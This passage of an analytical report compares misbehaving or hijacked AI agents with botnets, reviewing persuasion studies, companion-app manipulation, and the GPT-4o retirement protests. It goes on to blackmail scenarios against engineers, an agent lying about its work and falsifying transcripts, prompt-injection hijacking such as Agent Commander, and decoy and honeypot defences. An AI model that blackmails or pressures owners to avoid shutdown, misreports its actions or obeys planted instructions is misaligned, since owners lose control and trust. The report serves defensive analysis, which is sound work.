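An agent could also make its case openly, and experiments show that language models argue well in text. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people briefly debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents had personal details about the participant, such as demographic information. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time.

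An agent that reads its owner's email would know far more than that, but the extra knowledge may not make it much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personal information increased the average change of opinion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence increased it more, from 8.34 points to 10.60. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

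*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change of opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
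| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position they were assigned to hear, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI also persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

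Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

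The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after 5 to 10 months. That fading matters little when an owner is about to delete an agent, because one successful conversation could be enough to postpone the decision, and the agent could repeat its arguments every day.

These experiments provide little evidence of how well an agent could argue against its own removal. The participants were talking to strangers about public issues and had little to lose by changing their minds. An owner has direct experience of the agent, may be paying for it, and has reason to distrust its claims about its own usefulness. Owners could also reduce the AI's advantage by insisting on short answers and checking its claims elsewhere before deciding.

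### Attachment to a companion or a tool

Some owners may keep an agent because they are fond of it or need it for work, whether or not it argues to be kept. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye at the end of 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, then classified the 1,200 replies.

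On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something worth staying for. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion built on a language model doesn't have to produce them.

In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye message. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

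| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Further time spent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| It complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| It exists only for the user and begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

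Curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations better than enjoyment, which was no higher among the people who stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving.

Begging, the reply most like a plea against shutdown, had the smallest effect of the five manipulative replies. Even the most effective reply gained less than a minute and a half, which is far from persuading someone to keep a program. In another experiment, manipulative replies also made people more inclined to give up the app, so an agent that used them on its owner might be removed sooner.

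There is stronger evidence that attachment can affect a real decision to withdraw a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it, for example at work. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how most users felt.

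The campaign continued after winning GPT-4o's restoration to ChatGPT. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The restoration kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months, but OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite the protests, with about two weeks' notice.

Users organised the campaign to bring GPT-4o back, so it didn't require the model to have a wish to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people may oppose the retirement of a model designed for emotional rapport, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning seems right, although some users had practical reasons for wanting GPT-4o back, and a company can reasonably take those into account.

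OpenAI could eventually retire GPT-4o because it controlled the model. When an agent runs on an open-weight model on a home computer, no company can overrule an attached owner. Defenders would have to persuade each owner separately, and some might see removing the agent as losing a friend.

### Threatening the owner

Criminals already use ransomware such as CryptoLocker to threaten owners for money. An agent might threaten its owner to avoid being switched off. In a scenario Anthropic published in 2025, a model faced replacement and had information about an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

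The scenario was fictional, and these percentages can't be applied to agents in people's homes. But an agent that reads its owner's messages could easily learn something embarrassing, so the scenario somewhat resembles ordinary use.

Anthropic's newer models do much better on this test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats in which it had no tools for taking action. They think Claude, when put in an unfamiliar role as an agent, fell back on patterns from its earlier training, including those in science fiction about dangerous AI.

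Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

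According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. That is progress, but it doesn't prove that a model would never blackmail anyone. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

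Sonnet 4.5 may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. That result applies to one model, and Anthropic has since changed its training, so newer models might react differently.

Outside the laboratory, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after the maintainer rejected code it had submitted. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to force the maintainer to change their mind. The maintainer was a stranger to the agent, not its owner, and the dispute was about code, not about shutting the agent down.

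None of these cases involves a deployed agent that persuaded its owner to keep it running. The evidence on such omissions and blackmail comes from simulations, and the persuasion experiments were about other subjects. Users' attachment has affected a real decision, but through the users' own efforts. Omission and attachment seem more likely than threats to work on owners, because a threatened owner learns that something is badly wrong while they can still unplug the machine.

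### What owners can find out and do

An agent's ability to talk can also help defenders, because its owner can question it. Mirai's victims couldn't question their devices and often didn't know which one was infected. Their internet provider usually couldn't tell them, so it had to send instructions general enough for any camera, recorder or router. An agent's owner normally knows which program it is and where it runs.

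Owners can ask the agent what it has done, and precise questions work better than a general request for a report. In the training simulation, the project's leader asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini then admitted that it had loaded zeros and said the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission".

Questioning an agent isn't enough, because it can lie. In another run of that simulation, Gemini invented the measurements the team expected and directed a reviewer to a different file. The leader discovered this only by comparing the files. A careful owner would likewise compare the agent's account with its saved history, sent emails and recent file changes.

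An agent with full control of a machine can alter the logs there, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their own transcripts. An agent would find it harder to alter a model provider's bill or a bank statement. Thousands of unexplained calls to the model, or a payment for a server the owner never ordered, would be good reasons to investigate. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider's bill, but can still check the bank statement and the router's records.

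Owners can also delete the agent, but deletion may not remove everything. The OpenClaw simulation shows why they should look for backups on other services. They should also cancel the agent's API keys and rented servers, and change any passwords it knew, preferably from another device. Cancelling the keys stops any copy that depends on them, even if the owner doesn't know where that copy is.

All this requires some effort and suspicion from the owner. Many people clicked through OpenClaw's warnings when they installed it, so they are unlikely to audit its logs. Still, they have options that the owner of an infected camera never had. Software makers could make those options easier to use, for example by showing the agent's recent actions and spending on a page that the agent can't edit.

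### When police remove software from private machines

If owners don't act, police may want to remove the software themselves, as they did with Emotet. In another case, the US Justice Department and the FBI deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Hackers paid by the Chinese government had used this version of PlugX to control the machines and steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to send the malware a command that made it delete itself.

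The FBI tested the command before using it in the United States and confirmed that it removed PlugX without affecting the computers' legitimate functions or collecting their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the deletions, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. According to The Record, the department was able to delay disclosing the operation publicly until January.

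The Justice Department called the owners victims and said they were typically unaware of the infection. The FBI arranged to notify them through their internet providers. Deleting PlugX ended an outsider's unauthorised access and removed nothing the owners had chosen to install. This reasoning applies better to some agents than to others.

| How the agent came to cause harm | The owner's position | What deletion would take from the owner |
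|---|---|---|
| An intruder installed it on the machine | Victim, as with PlugX | Nothing the owner wanted |
| An outsider hijacked the owner's assistant | Victim of the hijacking, but still wants the assistant | The assistant and perhaps its memory |
| It harmed others while doing the owner's task | Possibly responsible for the harm | Software the owner chose to run |
| It pursued an end that nobody had given it | Might want it removed, or might not know or agree | Software the owner originally chose to run |

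The case for deleting an agent without the machine owner's agreement is strongest when an intruder installed it. If the owner installed it, the case is weaker because the owner agreed to have the software there, even if not to everything it does. Police could still argue that they had to protect other people from the agent, but that is a different justification from rescuing the owner, and a court might reasonably want to hear the owner's side first.

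Hijacked agents may also be harder to clean up. PlugX was a separate program, so the FBI could remove it and leave everything else alone. An outsider's instructions to an agent might sit in the same memory files as the owner's appointments and private notes. To remove only the instructions, police might have to read those files, whereas the command that removed PlugX collected no contents. If they deleted the whole agent instead, the owner would lose the assistant too.

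Deleting the agent secretly would also be harder. Few owners could notice that PlugX was gone, but someone who uses an assistant every day would soon notice if it disappeared. If nobody had explained the deletion, the owner might reinstall the agent from a backup that still contained the outsider's instructions.

Because the owner is involved, police can ask for permission, which they could seldom do with botnets. An owner who learns that an outsider is controlling the assistant may let an expert repair it, and then nobody has to delete it secretly. If the owner refuses or doesn't answer, a walled garden is less drastic than deletion. It can keep an agent on the home network from reaching most outside targets while leaving the owner's files alone. It would need stricter rules for release from quarantine than the Mirai version had, and internet providers would need a reason to pay for it.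 Çetin and colleagues found that providers had little incentive to expand quarantine even for malware that no customer wanted.

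## Can outsiders stop or redirect an agent by talking to it?

A bot responds only to commands in its operator's format, and some botnets have also required a signature, so nobody can talk a bot out of an attack. An agent, however, reads emails, web pages and chat messages from all sorts of people and may act on what it reads. Attackers can use this to take over a working agent, and defenders can use it to mislead an agent that attacks them.

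Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to tell which part it should obey. For this reason, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a structural feature of agents built on these models rather than a fixable bug. Developers can make it succeed less often, but they can't yet rule it out.

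### Hijacked agents as bots

*Agent Commander*, a March 2026 demonstration by Embrace The Red, is the clearest example of agents working as bots. A security researcher hijacked OpenClaw and two similar assistants, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, by planting text in material they read, such as an email or a document. The agents then regularly checked the researcher's server for tasks written in ordinary English. In one task, OpenClaw opened an email inbox, took a screenshot and uploaded it.

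MITRE's *AI Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same technique and adds that attackers may tell the agent not to report its actions to the user. Of all agents, those hijacked this way are the most like bots, because they secretly take orders from an outsider's server. Seizing that server would leave the planted instructions on each machine until someone removed them.

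Hijacked agents follow instructions less reliably than bots, though. One agent in the demonstration eventually ignored the planted instructions, and another noticed them while summarising its notes for the day. Others sometimes followed them only in part. An operator therefore can't rely on hijacked agents the way Mirai's operators relied on their bots. The operator also can't easily lock out rivals, because an agent that still reads email remains vulnerable to other attackers.

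Embrace The Red gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that a botnet like this is possible. How easily an agent could be hijacked depended partly on its model. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching attacks, though the researcher still found reliable ways past it. NanoClaw was very easy to hijack when it fell back on a much older model. Owners who use a cheap model for routine checks run a similar risk.

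Criminals already use prompt injection, but not necessarily to build botnets. According to Anthropic, the Russian-speaking criminal who switched to keys stolen from an AI company's testing system got them by planting instructions that made the system reveal its credentials. The criminal then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. Attackers may target an agent just to steal the valuable passwords it holds, even if they have no further use for the agent.

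### Strangers who simply ask

An outsider may not need a hidden instruction to stop or redirect an agent. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could run commands, send email and chat on Discord, a messaging service. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

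In one set of tests, people who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer files and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, even ones that had no apparent purpose and did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused when a researcher asked for the Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

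Shapira and colleagues give no figure more precise than "most" because they wanted to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counted similar failures on fixed tasks. OpenClaw kept the user's trust in 74% of the runs that contained a trap, compared with 94% for another assistant, Fo. But these failures include leaking information and falsely reporting success, and some arose because OpenClaw lacked a tool. We still don't know how often agents obey strangers in ordinary use.

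Agents also struggled to tell their owners from impostors. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in an existing Discord conversation, the agent detected that the account was different and refused to obey. In a new private conversation, it accepted the same false name, deleted its memory and instruction files, and gave the researcher administrative control. Giving the agent its owner's permanent account number would partly solve this on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services would need a check that works on all of them.

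A stranger persuaded one agent to stop, but not for long. The agent had published several researchers' names without asking. One of them complained and rejected every remedy until the agent agreed to leave the Discord server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but still replied whenever someone new wrote to it. When its owner told it to stay on the server, it agreed at once. A defender who talks someone else's agent into stopping therefore can't rely on it not to start again.

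The agents did resist some outsiders. They saw through instructions hidden in images and fake system messages, and one refused to forge an email's sender however the researcher presented the request. Another agent warned a fellow agent that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both, and the fellow agent said it would stop complying. The agents were generally better at spotting requests that looked like attacks than at spotting harmful requests that looked routine.

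### Turning the weakness against attackers

An attacking agent has to read whatever its target sends back, so defenders can also plant text in those replies. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built decoy services whose replies made an attacker's model disrupt its own work. They reported that this was over 95% effective against the automated attackers of the time.

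Planted text can also reveal that a visitor is an agent. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot that combined planted text with measurements of response time. The researchers' own agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, much faster than a person could. But most ordinary bots were just as fast, so timing alone can't distinguish an agent from a bot.

These methods have become less effective. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of fixed deception, including planted instructions, on six newer models. On average, the deceptions affected fewer than a fifth of the agents' steps. Developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, which protects owners from hijackers but also makes attackers' agents harder for defenders to stop or redirect this way.

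Newer decoys give the agent false surroundings instead of instructions. AgentSnare, the system Wang and colleagues built, invents files and services as the attacker explores. About half of the attackers' tool calls went to these decoys. Across 60 pairings of an attacking model with a vulnerable web application, no attacker broke into the real target in any of its three attempts.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) went further and moved attackers away from the real target. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's code and plans fake pages and passwords. An ordinary program then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake password, opens a decoy page or attacks where the model predicted an attack, the program sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

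This was tested on Claude Opus 4.8 and on ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its July 2026 release.

| Attacker and number of tasks | Real target compromised, no decoys | Real target compromised, with decoys | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
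| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

Nine of the 40 tasks in the second row had no valid run with decoys, but the difference is still large. ARTEX could often break in, but into the wrong place. Across all the ARTEX tests with decoys, including a more elaborate version of the defence, it reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs, so better models may be harder to fool.

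Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well. They also identified each attacker by a fixed connection. On the internet, an attacker that changed its address or account might return to the real application as a new visitor.

### What decoys add to ordinary security

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of a decoy from the effect of closing the leak it replaced. A small model attacked a service in 20 sessions under each of three arrangements. It stole the records in every session when the service leaked a real key, and in none when the leak was closed. When a fake key replaced the real one, the model again stole nothing, but it used the fake key in 19 sessions and the system cut it off.

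Closing the leak provided all the protection, and the decoy showed who was attacking. This doesn't contradict Roh and colleagues' result, because Ghifiardi knew where the leak was, while their system had to protect applications without being told what the flaw was. The decoys' position also mattered. In an earlier trial, another model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and went straight for the real key.

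Traditional decoys rely on the assumption that legitimate users never touch them, so any contact is a strong sign of an attack. That assumption is less safe when the users include agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake key, used it and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends temporary, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in the study.

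Defenders can also use decoys to identify the attacker's software. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built services that release their bait only after the agent has supplied something informative, such as a written reason for a change. Many agents named their model when asked. The researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using these names or, when the names didn't help, the agents' writing style. In a separate test, they identified the software around the model, out of four candidates, in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still left clues in their writing. If the identified model is hosted, defenders know which provider could suspend the account.

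### Attackers who expect decoys

Attackers can prepare their agents for these defenses. *Say Shibboleth* cites tests in which an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed telltale signs, and in 19% when it didn't. *Rouxii* (2026) also reports that agents given instructions for exploiting flaws in the honeypots succeeded in sabotaging them 67% of the time. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) proposes a more cautious attacker that screens machines before connecting and leaves if one looks suspicious.

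Rouxii's targets were widely used honeypots whose code anyone can study. A decoy made for one application, like those in Roh and colleagues' study, should be harder to prepare for, although they did not test an attacker with a procedure for detecting deception. An agent that avoids every suspicious machine will probably also miss some real targets.

### Models that refuse

A bot carries out any command it can parse, but a model may refuse a harmful one. Refusal rates vary widely between models, even on similar tasks. In Air and colleagues' self-copying tests, refusals ranged from zero to 62% of runs.

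Sometimes a refusal prevents only the worst part of a plan. Anthropic describes a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic whose operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator continued the propaganda without the names, using claims from anonymous sources instead.

Refusals can also make attackers work harder. CivAI's *Takeaways from the Anthropic cyberattack report* describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations made real sacrifices to avoid triggering Claude's safeguards. CivAI also thought Claude still had a substantial advantage over open models on long tasks, which would explain why the group accepted those sacrifices.

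Refusals have a limited effect because attackers can switch models. Some have already left Claude for open-weight models, which anyone with the files can retrain to refuse less. The better those models become, the less an attacker loses by switching. Axios notes that the government surveillance operations Anthropic uncovered had not needed the company's most powerful models, so a somewhat weaker replacement may be good enough for many purposes.

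The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is a poor test of these safeguards because, according to Sabin, the agents' safety classifiers, which are meant to catch harmful activity, were off during the exercise.

Refusal also gives an owner some protection against hijackers, but mainly when the outsider's request looks harmful. An agent is less likely to refuse to forward an email or move a file, because these are normal tasks for an assistant. Providers also block more than defenders would want. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the Chinese provider of Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off an agent's answers about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, giving only "unknown error" as the explanation.

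### Who gains more

Outsiders' ability to influence an agent by messaging it currently helps attackers more than it helps ordinary owners. A personal assistant has to read strangers' messages to be useful, and it often has access to its owner's accounts. An attacker can try many messages and may need only one to work. Few owners run decoys at home, and most would struggle to tell a hijacked agent from one behaving oddly for another reason.

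The advantage can shift to defenders when an agent attacks a well-run network, because they control much of what it sees. They need to place decoys in advance where the agent is likely to look, and recognise the agent before it reaches anything valuable. These defences work best against attackers that don't expect them.

Better resistance to prompt injection should help owners more than attackers. It would weaken defences that depend on planted instructions, but an attacking agent would still have to rely on some of the information its target shows it. Roh and colleagues' decoys exploit that reliance and don't require the agent to follow an outsider's instructions.
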